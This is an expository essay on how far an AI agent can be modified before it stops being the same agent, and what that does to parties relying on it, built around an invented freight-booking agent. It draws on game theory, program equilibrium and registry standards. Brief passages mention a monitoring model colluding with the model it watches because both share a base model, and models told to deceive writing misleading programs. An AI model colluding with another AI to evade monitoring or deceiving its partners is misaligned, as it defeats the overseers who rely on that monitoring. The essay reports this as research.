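# When a modified AI agent stops being the same agent, and what that does to other parties' expectations

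## What can change in an AI agent, and what "the same agent" can mean

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a booking service, an email account or a database. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, with instructions, tools, code and stored memory. Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to act. The agent's owner, the person or organisation that controls it, can replace any of its parts while the agent keeps its name, account and customers.

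Anyone who had planned around the old agent then has to work out whether they are still dealing with it. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes a way to measure how stable an agent stays over time. Perrier and Bennett write that it is unclear how much an agent may change, and in what way, before it is no longer the same agent. The question is still open, and it is hardest when the agent belongs to someone other than the party relying on it.

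Suppose an importer delegates its freight booking to an agent that a freight company owns and rents out to many importers. The agent compares carriers, reserves space on ships and trucks, and sends a confirmation of each booking to the importer and to a warehouse near the port, which schedules its unloading staff accordingly. The warehouse has no contract with the freight company and has never instructed the agent, yet it pays idle workers whenever a confirmed truck doesn't arrive. The importer and the warehouse are both relying parties, meaning that they act on an expectation of how the agent will behave. Neither can see inside the agent or stop its owner from changing it.

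### The parts of an agent

The freight agent has six parts that someone could change. Together, at any given moment, they make up its configuration.

| Part | In the freight agent | Who controls it | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The language model that reads requests and chooses actions | A developer trains it; the owner picks which one to use | The developer updates or retires it, or the owner switches to another |
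| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as which carriers to prefer | The owner | Someone edits the text |
| Tools | Connections to carriers' booking systems and to email | The owner selects them; carriers and outside developers maintain many of them | A carrier alters its booking interface, or the owner grants or removes access |
| Orchestration code | The program that calls the model, runs its tool requests and sends confirmations | The owner, often on top of another firm's framework | New software releases |
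| Memory | Notes on past shipments and on the importer's preferences | The agent writes it; the owner stores it and can edit it | It grows with use |
| Host | The machines and accounts on which everything runs | The owner or a cloud provider | A move to another server, or new access rights |

An agent's owner may not control all of these parts. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes something like serial numbers for AI systems, distinguishes the developer of a system, the deployer that runs it for users, the people who write plugins (software that connects an AI system to an outside service), and the firms that provide those services. One company can hold several of these roles. Deployers can also form chains, in which one firm runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. So even if the freight company changes nothing for a month,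 its agent's configuration can change because the model's developer or one of the carriers changed something.

The parts also differ in how easily people can see a change and guess its effect. Anyone who compares the old and new system prompts can see what was edited. Switching to a new model may change only one line in a settings file, even though billions of parameters differ between the models. Memory is readable, but it is hard to tell from a note how it will change what the agent does.

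Memory matters more than its place in the table might suggest. Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Position* that a language model keeps no record from one call to the next, so it can use earlier text only if the surrounding software puts that text back in. When the freight agent appears to remember last week's shipment, the orchestration code has fetched a note and pasted it into the model's input. If the code shortens or rewords that text, an earlier decision can disappear.

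Researchers don't agree on which of these parts belong to the agent. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, define an agent as the combination of the model, the state that the deployer controls (a persona, memories, standing rules), and the protocol through which tasks reach it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, leave the model out. Their persistent agent consists of an identity record, a memory and a versioned "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, while the model, the host and the outer program that runs the model are replaceable. If the freight company switches models, Zhao and Zhao would say it still has the same agent, provided that the agent's records carry over properly. Kang and colleagues would first ask whether the agent still behaves as it did. Zhao and Zhao say explicitly that their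 kind of continuity doesn't guarantee the same behavior.

### One agent, many instances

The freight company sells one booking agent, but it may have hundreds of copies running at any moment. An instance is one running copy, with its own user and history. Chan and colleagues attach their identifiers to instances because two instances of one system can behave differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. Someone investigating a bad booking needs to know which instance made it.

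Instances are less clearly separate than individual people or aircraft. When a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, the conversation branches, and Chan and colleagues count the branches as separate instances with a shared past. If a program merges two users' conversations, they count the result as a third instance, because the two originals could continue alongside it. They suggest that an instance's identifier could include information about its ancestors, because a malfunction before a branch may matter to people dealing with either copy afterward.

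Writers of technical standards face the same ambiguity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet protocols. Participants discussed login standards that have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Agents that create subagents make this worse, since a service may be dealing with a copy that existed for only a few minutes. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or seventeen.

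In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user in a conversation is talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On that view, the importer deals with something much closer to an instance than to the product in the freight company's catalogue.

The distinction matters to relying parties because it determines which of them a change affects. A new system prompt can affect every customer's instance as soon as the freight company rolls it out. Notes that accumulate in the importer's memory store affect the importer's instance and, through its bookings, the warehouse, but not other customers of the same product.

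### One continuing thing, or two things alike

In ordinary speech, "same" can mean alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Two new phones from one production line are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. An oak is numerically identical to the sapling it grew from, although they have few qualities in common. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) contrasts the growing tree with a burning log, which ceases to exist and leaves ash, a numerically different thing.

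Both senses apply to the freight agent. If the freight company starts two instances from one configuration, they are alike but separate. The importer's instance may be the same continuing thing in June as it was in January, though its habits have changed.

The two senses also follow different logic. If A is the very same thing as B, and B is the very same thing as C, then A is the very same thing as C, but the same isn't true of being nearly alike. Suppose the importer treats two versions of the agent as equivalent if the share of confirmed bookings that fall through differs by no more than one percentage point. If three successive versions have rates of 2.0%, 2.9% and 3.8%, the second is equivalent to the first and the third to the second, but the third is not equivalent to the first.

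The formal definition that Perrier and Bennett give in *Agent Identity Evals* deals with likeness, and it guards against part of this problem. Write $x_k(t)$ for the value of the agent's attribute number $k$ at time $t$, let $d$ measure the distance between two values, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance. The agent's identity over a period $P$ is then the set of attributes that never stray too far, which means those whose largest gap between any two moments $s$ and $t$ in the period stays within the tolerance:

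$$\max_{s,\,t\,\in\,P} \; d\big(x_k(s),\, x_k(t)\big) \;\le\; \epsilon$$

Because the definition compares every pair of times, and not only neighbouring ones, a slow drift eventually shows. But the result depends on which attributes someone lists, how large a tolerance they allow and how long a period they choose. With the other choices fixed, a longer period can only remove attributes from the set. Nobody can read a cut-off from this formula. Its use is to show what a person has to settle before asking whether the agent has stayed the same. (Perrier and Bennett also assume that closeness within the tolerance sorts an agent's states into clean classes of equivalents. The three booking rates above show that it need not.)

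The classic puzzle about numerical identity is the Ship of Theseus. A crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time until no original plank remains, and the question is whether it is still the same ship. Arbel and colleagues describe a software equivalent in which an agent starts on one model and over time receives updated weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a modified system prompt and new conversational context. They conclude that psychological continuity, the usual approach to identity for persons, leaves open how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

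A second version of the puzzle, usually credited to Thomas Hobbes, is closer to what software owners face. Someone saves the old planks and builds a ship out of them, so two ships could now be the original, the one that stayed in service and the one made of the original timber. Building the second ship takes years, but software can be duplicated with a copy command that leaves the original intact. The freight company can upgrade the importer's agent on Monday and keep an exact copy of last week's version running for another client under the same name. It can also choose how much to copy. Arbel and colleagues list the options of copying the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far.

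A name or serial number can't settle which copy continues the original, because copying duplicates both. Zhao and Zhao therefore require a recorded lineage, meaning a chain of authorised versions, and allow at most one copy at a time to act as the successor. They also distinguish five operations that people often treat as the same. Restarting an agent recreates its process in the same setting. Migrating it replaces the model, the outer program, the host or the chat channel. An agent evolves within its lineage when its owner revises its body, and it is replicated when someone runs the same saved state twice at once. Forking it creates a separately governed agent with a new identity.

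### Same for what purpose?

Ferrario credits John Locke with seeing that "man" and "person" have different criteria of identity, so a question about whether something is the same must specify what kind of thing it is. In Ferrario's general version of this idea, each kind has its own relation that two items must satisfy to count as the same thing of that kind. The freight agent belongs to several kinds at once. It is a software product, an account with a carrier and a source of confirmations, and these need not begin or end at the same time.

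The AI safety essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes several technical kinds of sameness. Two outputs can come from identical weights, or only from models that share an initial training run. They can also share a context, a memory store or a reward during training. The essay applies these distinctions to collusion. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and both descend from the same base model, the two might share bad goals and find it easier to coordinate, even if they share no memory. The memory store matters for plans that build up over many sessions. The monitor and the monitored model can therefore be the same AI by ancestry but different AIs by memory, and no further fact determines which description is the real one.

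In law, Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals that legal incentives could influence. A model swap at the freight company leaves thin identity intact, since the same people still answer for the agent, but it could disturb thick identity. Security staff need a different notion of identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, tests whether an agent behaves in line with its declared identity. It treats this as separate from cryptographic identity and from proof that two running programs belong to the same security account.

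Users also form their own view of whether an agent is the same. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes what a system technically preserves, what evidence of this reaches the user, and whether the user then judges it to be the same. The user's judgment may not match what was preserved. The importer's full history might survive a migration, but an unfamiliar writing style could convince the importer that this is a different agent. Or the chat window and old messages might look unchanged even though a different model is behind them.

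Sometimes a service should ask for something other than an agent's identity. Flanagan observes that knowing which software makes a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that what a service needs to know depends on the problem it is trying to solve. A carrier may only need proof that the agent has authority to book, and the warehouse may only need trucks to arrive at the confirmed times. Once the warehouse has said what it relies on, its question has right and wrong answers, though the right answers may differ from those to the importer's question.

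### Four changes to the freight agent

Four test changes, with invented figures, illustrate these differences. In each, the agent keeps its name and customers, and the freight company still owns it.

In change (a), the freight company replaces the model but keeps the prompts, memory, tools and code. Owners do this routinely, to save money or because a developer has retired the old model. It can alter behaviour, though it doesn't always. Kang and colleagues gave three different models the same persona, memory and rules, then put each through workplace scenarios with pressure to break a rule. The rate of compliant decisions differed by 3.3 percentage points for one pair of models and 2.5 for another, while the third pair showed no detectable difference. The 2.5-point difference is barely statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the effect depends on which two models are involved.

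In change (b), the company's engineers tidy 10,000 lines of orchestration code. They rename variables, merge duplicated functions and split long files into short ones. By assumption, the agent produces exactly the outputs it would have produced without these edits. This is the largest edit the agent has ever had, by number of lines changed.

In change (c), an engineer alters one line so that the agent sends the confirmation as soon as it has submitted the booking request, instead of waiting for the carrier to accept. Carriers sometimes cancel space they have already accepted, so 2% of confirmed bookings fell through even before the change. Now 5% do, and the warehouse schedules staff for each of those arrivals. The importer receives confirmations sooner, with the same wording as before.

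In change (d), the model, prompt and code stay exactly as they were on the day the importer signed up. Over several months, though, the agent accumulates notes about which carriers answered quickly, which routes ran late and what the importer complained about, and the orchestration code feeds these notes back to the model with each new request. There is good reason to treat this history as a working part of the agent. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave models a work history that another model had produced, and found that the recipients tended to pick up its habits. In one shopping task, a small model working from its own history searched with short queries and bought the wrong item. When given a stronger model's history, which recorded the same correct earlier purchases, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right item. The experiment transferred histories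 between models, so it doesn't measure how far a single agent drifts as its own notes accumulate.

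## Working out what other parties rely on

The warehouse relies on one word from the freight agent, "confirmed", which it takes to mean that a carrier has accepted the booking. It has never seen the agent's model, prompt or code, and has no reason to care about them. After change (c), the early confirmation, the agent still sends "confirmed", but the word is weaker evidence that a truck will come. Judging whether a change matters requires finding out what other parties expected and what they did because of it.

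### Shared expectations

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of how expectations sustain a practice. He starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to do whatever fits with what the others do. Drivers, for example, don't much mind which side of the road they use, so long as everyone uses the same one. For Lewis, a convention is a regular way of behaving that solves such a problem. Each person expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if they do. This is all common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

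The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us". Carriers and warehouses could have used "confirmed" for any submitted booking request. They happen to use it for accepted ones, and the word is useful to each of them because the others use it that way. This example is close to Lewis's own interest. Lepore and Stone write in *David Lewis on Convention* that he particularly wanted to explain how people know what words mean.

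Shared expectations of an AI agent are beliefs about its conduct that several parties hold and know one another to hold. Because they consist partly of beliefs about other people's beliefs, a change can damage them even if the agent's conduct stays the same. Suppose the freight company makes a silent change, meaning one it doesn't tell relying parties about. It switches to a new model that handles confirmations just as the old one did. A rumour of the switch reaches the warehouse, which starts waiting for trucks to arrive before it calls in staff. Drivers now have to queue, so the trucking firm sends them to another port. The confirmations are as reliable as ever, but the arrangement that depended on them has ended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume held in 1740 that useful conventions would disappear if people didn't know what behaviour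 to expect from one another.

Some practices are less fragile. In some evolutionary models, conventions persist without common knowledge, and a warehouse that follows confirmations out of habit may never hear the rumour or think about it. The risk is greatest where a mistake would be serious enough to make people stop and think.

### How much doubt a joint effort survives

Game theorists study this kind of fragility with the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose several firms at the port could run a shared night shift, with each firm's agent committing its trucks, staff or equipment. A firm earns 4 if everyone takes part and 0 if it takes part and anyone else stays out. It earns 3 if it keeps to its own daytime schedule. If $p$ is the probability that all the others take part, joining is worth $4p$ on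 average, so a firm should join only if

$$4p \ge 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 0.75.$$

Suppose that each agent independently has a 0.95 probability of being unchanged, and that a changed agent stays out. With $n$ firms, each depends on $n-1$ others, so $p = 0.95^{\,n-1}$. The night shift can go ahead with six firms, where $p = 0.95^5 \approx 0.774$, but not with seven, where $p = 0.95^6 \approx 0.735$. There is about a 70% chance that none of the seven agents has changed, but even then every firm stays out and earns 3 instead of 4.

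Two of the seven firms have to prove that their agents are unchanged before all seven can go ahead. If only one did, the other six would each face five doubtful agents and be willing to join. But the firm that supplied the proof would still face six, so it would stay out and the shift would fail.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If working alone paid 2 instead of 3, firms would need only 50% confidence, and up to fourteen could cooperate. If a changed agent still took part half the time, the limit would be twelve. Whether the agents change independently matters even more. If they all run on one developer's model, and only an update to that model could change them, they change together or not at all, so $p$ is 0.95 however many firms there are. However, an update may then stop every agent from cooperating on the same night.

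A party can decline to cooperate just because it thinks the other party has doubts. Suppose firm A is certain that firm B's agent is unchanged, but B puts only a 70% probability on A's agent being unchanged. B stays out because 70% is below the 75% threshold. If A knows what B thinks, A stays out too.

### How much change a long relationship survives

Many firms deal with the same agent repeatedly, and the prospect of future business gives both sides a reason to cooperate. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other party does. Over many rounds, each party can threaten to stop cooperating for good after the first defection.

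Write $\delta$ for the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Let $c$ be the chance, each round, that a change to an agent ends the relationship before the next one. Future rounds count only if they happen, so the effective discount factor is $\beta = \delta(1-c)$. Cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\beta)$. Defecting now is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation survives if

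$$\frac{3}{1-\beta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \beta \ge \tfrac12.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, this holds for any $c$ up to $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or about 44% per round. Less patient parties can tolerate less change, and with $\delta = 0.6$ the limit is about 17%.

The same limit applies if the relationship continues after the change but the new agent has no record of what happened before. The new agent will treat a loyal partner and a cheat alike, so its future behavior gives a partner no reason to choose loyalty over cheating before the change. An owner who wipes an agent's memory therefore weakens other parties' reasons to treat the agent well before the wipe, unless something else, such as reputation, preserves the record.

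So far, both parties have learned of a change before they next had to act. Now suppose the other agent silently changes into one that always defects. The relying party finds out by cooperating and getting 0, after which both sides defect for good. With $\delta = 0.9$, cooperating until then is worth $(3+6c)/(0.1+0.9c)$, and defecting straight away is worth $14-4c$. Cooperating is the better choice only while $c$ is below about 32%. With these payoffs, warning the other party in advance raises that threshold to 44% per round.

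Both games use invented payoffs, so nobody should apply the percentages to a real port. The games are still useful for showing that it matters how many parties there are, how long they expect to deal with each other, and how thin their margin is. In the games, two parties with a long future can tolerate frequent changes, while seven firms with a thin margin can't tolerate a 5% chance of one.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

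The parties in these games have to guess whether an agent has changed, but software could in principle check. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a stable set of programs a program equilibrium.

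The idea extends to any number of players and to many other games. Each program contains a list of punishments, one for each player who might deviate. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach with independently chosen strategies, provided each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. The players have to agree on a programming language, and every program must be certain to finish running.

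Cooperation that depends on exact copying is very brittle. In *49*, a podcast interview with Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that the programs would stop cooperating if one contained an extra space, or if it said "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" in place of the original wording. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) makes the same point about a changed comment, which the computer ignores. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

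For the freight agent, this rule wrongly ends cooperation after change (b), the tidying of 10,000 lines of code that alters no output. It also misses change (d), the slow build-up of notes, if the comparison covers the program but not its memory. A relying party could keep a list of acceptable versions, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody has to decide in advance which versions belong on it. That objection seems weaker for a certifier, which exists to make such decisions.

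### Proving or simulating what the other program will do

Researchers have tried to write programs that respond to what another program does, regardless of how it was written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

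Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does, and write $\Box$ for "it is provable that". By design, a proof of $A$ makes the second program cooperate, so $\Box A \to B$. Likewise $\Box B \to A$. Together these give

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B),$$

and Löb's theorem then yields $A \wedge B$, so both cooperate. The two programs may use different programming languages, and even different systems of logic within limits. Since FairBot needs a proof before it cooperates, nobody can trick it into cooperating with a defector, as long as its logic is sound. It does cooperate with programs that would have cooperated anyway, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot adds a second test, a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

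Programs of this family treat two opponents alike if the two provably behave alike, so the tidied freight code would cause no trouble. But Barasz and colleagues also prove that if two programs in the family behave differently towards any member of it, some third program cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Any change in behaviour, however small, could therefore matter to some possible partner. They don't expect such a program to arise naturally, but no general test can show that a change in behaviour is harmless to everyone, which is a good reason to ask the actual relying parties what they need.

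The practical obstacles are large. Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, accept that the computations might be impossibly long, and leave open the case of games with more than two players. It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network, such as a language model, will output.

Simulation avoids the need for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and each program above it in the chain copies that move. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the chain averages 20 runs. The program resembles the strategy "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating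 and then copies its partner's last move.

If the chance of unconditional cooperation is too high, opponents do better by always defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are as above. An opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability $\epsilon$ and 1 otherwise, for an average of $1+3\epsilon$. This is no more than the 3 from cooperating if $\epsilon$ is at most 2/3. Oesterheld also shows that the simulating program and several proof-based ones cooperate with one another, though PrudentBot needs a suitable setting. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

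*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that with three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts $2-2\epsilon$ new simulations on average. Each of those does the same, so for small $\epsilon$ the process may never end. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help, because a program that sees its opponent defect can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, so that they agree on how deep the simulations go. They prove that without this shared source, no simulation-based program can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's can.

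Simulation works on neural networks because it only requires running them. But the importer would need a working copy of the freight agent, including the memory of the instance it deals with, and the freight company is unlikely to provide one.

None of this work defines how much difference a good partner should tolerate. Oesterheld told Filan that "robustness" in this field is still an intuitive notion without a formal definition. It isn't clear, for example, how much the other side should punish a partner that starts cooperating 95% of the time instead of always.

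### Cooperating with agents that are similar enough

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand, rather than the other agent's source code. It cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. They differ only in their thresholds. Each sees the gap between the thresholds plus some random noise between 0 and 1, and defects if that number exceeds its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the number never exceeds them and both agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold by a small amount $x$, the gap becomes $x$. That agent then defects whenever $x$ plus the noise exceeds $1-x$, which happens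 with probability $2x$, and it gains 1 each time. Its opponent also sees the wider gap and defects with probability $x$, and the first agent loses 3 each time. On average the first agent gains $2x$ and loses $3x$, so it has no reason to lower its threshold. This holds as long as the other agent's cooperation is worth at least 2.

Cheating fails here because it changes the number. If the number never changed, the agents would learn nothing from it and would be left with the ordinary game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitably chosen measure, one number can support any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. They also trained neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. When the networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs ended up partly cooperating.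 Without this first stage, training generally led to mutual defection. Even the successful networks became less cooperative as they trained against each other, and the method may teach an agent to cooperate with partners that are too different from it.

The number is given in the experiments, but a relying party has to choose what it measures, which is the hard part. If it counted edited lines, it would be 10,000 for change (b) and 1 for change (c), so a warehouse using it would reject the harmless edit and accept the harmful one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a less crude measure, the number of edits that separate two programs' syntax trees, which are diagrams of how their code fits together. In its simulations with eight programs, cooperation rose as the programs had more information about each other, except in narrow ranges where they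 had little. But this measure would also count the tidying as a change, because merging duplicated functions alters a syntax tree. The warehouse needs a measure that compares how often confirmed trucks arrive.

### Language models as readers

Programs used to be bad at analysing each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), which has players write strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret, describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could see their opponents' code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

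Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 strategy programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time. So a language model can usually still predict what a program will do after the kind of renaming that defeats an exact-copy check. These models were from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

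Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model write programs to play against each other, with a chance to rewrite them after each of ten stages. The programs could read the opponent's current code as they ran, but they did this much less after the first stage. The models still adapted each new program to what they had seen of their opponents in the previous stage. The importer is in a similar position, because it plans around last week's version of an agent that may have changed since. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote programs mainly to mislead the reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents overall. The experiments covered only two-player games with complete access to the code.

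In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their opponent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, and not at all above that.

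The models' decisions depended much less on where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told some of them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified such a score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Models that read another model's reasoning also tended to rate it as very similar to themselves, even on a hard exam where their answers differed widely. A high score can therefore lead an agent to cooperate even when the score contains no information about the partner. If a relying party's agent uses similarity scores, somebody has to check what the scores measure and whether they predate the partner's latest change.

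Kundu and colleagues also found cooperation much harder to get with more than two players. In their theory, each agent assumes that another will copy its change of strategy with probability $b$. The equilibrium payoff can then fall below the best payoff from identical play by up to $1-b^{\,n-1}$ of the game's payoff range. With $b = 0.95$ and seven players, that is about 26%. The seven-firm night shift failed because of the same exponent, $n-1$.

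### What a relying party should write down

An owner can't work out from its own code what other parties depend on. The freight company may not know that the warehouse uses the freight company's confirmations to schedule staff, so the warehouse has to tell it. The table shows a short, invented example of what the importer and the warehouse might record.

| What to record | Importer | Warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
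| Outcomes | Goods reach the port by the agreed date and within budget | A truck arrives for each confirmed booking |
| Limits | No single booking above $5,000 without approval | At most 4 in 100 confirmed trucks fail to arrive |
| Timing | A week's notice of any change in how the agent chooses carriers | Notice of any change to confirmations before 4 p.m., when it fixes the next day's shifts |
| Confidentiality | Other customers never see its prices or suppliers | Competitors never see its staffing or spare capacity |
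| Who relies on it in turn | Shops waiting for stock | A staffing agency and its workers |

Each outcome should describe something the relying party plans around and can observe. "The agent still runs on the same model" is a poor entry for the warehouse, because the model could stay the same while confirmations got worse. But the importer might have reason to name the model, for example if its insurer had approved only that one.

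A limit should be based on what failure costs. Suppose the warehouse schedules staff whenever a truck is confirmed, which saves it $40 if the truck comes and costs it $960 if it doesn't. If a fraction $f$ of confirmed trucks fail to arrive, the average gain per booking is $40(1-f) - 960f$, or $40 - 1000f$ dollars. At the original failure rate of 2%, the warehouse gains $20 a booking. After change (c), at 5%, it loses $10. It breaks even at 4%, and above that rate it would do better to ignore confirmations. For the importer, limits also cover what the agent may do without asking.

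The timing entry depends on when a plan becomes hard to undo. If the warehouse hears at 3 p.m. that confirmations now mean less, it can still cut the next day's shifts. If it hears at 4:30, it can't use the news until the following day. The relying party should also record how long it expects to depend on the agent, since a one-off shipment and a five-year contract require different amounts of notice.

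Confidentiality needs its own entry because a leak needn't affect any booking. The freight company could connect its agent to a new tool that shares shipment data with a competitor, and every truck would still arrive on time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates that would cover what data an agent collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy it is allowed. A relying party can use those headings in its own list even without a certificate. It may also want to keep part of that list private, because if the freight company learns that the warehouse will tolerate a 4% failure rate, it has little reason to stay at 2%.

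The rest of the list is more useful if other people see it, whether or not it has legal force. Lewis's conventions depend on people knowing what the others expect, and a private note in the warehouse's files doesn't tell anyone else what the warehouse expects. The last row is the easiest to leave out, since the parties in it may not know that an AI agent is involved. The staffing agency sends workers when the warehouse asks for them, and has never heard of the freight company. If the freight company announces change (c) to its customers, the news goes to the importer, and it reaches the warehouse and the agency only if someone has written down that they need it.

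## Choosing what has to stay constant

The warehouse's list describes outcomes, which take time to observe. When the warehouse fixes the next day's shifts at 4 p.m., it can't know which of that day's trucks will come. But it can check a record then, such as an entry in a registry or a fingerprint of the agent's software. If the record hasn't changed, the warehouse can treat the agent as the one it knows.

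Engineers have proposed at least five kinds of record that could be used to tell whether a modified agent is still the same agent. The result for several of the changes an owner is likely to make depends on which record is used, so a certifier that adopts one settles much of what counts as the same agent.

### A registry entry or a key

An agent can simply be whatever a given name points to. ERC-8004 works this way. It is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. In Ethereum's text of the standard, each agent is a token, a ledger entry of the type that people also use to trade digital art. The registry numbers its tokens in order. An agent's full identifier consists of a label for the family of blockchains, the number of the particular chain, the address of the registry and the agent's own number. The freight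 agent might be number 22 on chain 1, Ethereum's main network:

$$\langle\, \text{eip155} : 1 : \text{registry address},\; 22 \,\rangle$$

The token points to a registration file, which holds the agent's name, its description and the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can point the token to a different file at any time or sell the token, and the identifier stays the same in both cases.

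Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a guide from a blockchain services company, describes two addresses for each agent. The owner's address controls the agent's identity token, while the agent signs with a separate wallet. If someone steals the wallet's key, the owner can authorise a new wallet and keep the agent's identity. When the owner transfers the token, the registry automatically removes the old wallet's address, so the new owner can't sign as the agent until they authorise their own wallet. The agent's past ratings stay with the token.

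An identifier this minimal has the advantage of lasting. The importer, the warehouse and a dozen carriers can refer to agent 22 for years, through any number of upgrades and even a sale, and all mean the same entry. People need a fixed way to refer to an agent before they can discuss whether it has changed.

But the entry certifies very little. According to Ethereum's text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless, and leaves that to ratings and independent checks. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* points out that the standard can't verify that a running agent follows its published description. There may not even be a running agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only about 7% had a valid registration file that listed at least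 one service, and 53% of the entries on Ethereum's main network pointed to no file.

An agent's ownership record may not even show who controls the agent. Ethereum's *ERC 8217* describes how to bind an agent's registration to another token, so that whoever holds that token controls the agent. If the holder sells the token, the buyer gains control, but the agent's ownership record doesn't change. The rule that erases the wallet depends on a transfer of the agent's own token, so it would need a different trigger to cover such a sale.

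An owner with a bad record can also register the same agent again under a new number, because new entries cost little. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on reputation in agent markets, distinguishes an agent's "protocol identity" from its "economic identity", and notes that ERC-8004 supplies only the protocol identity.

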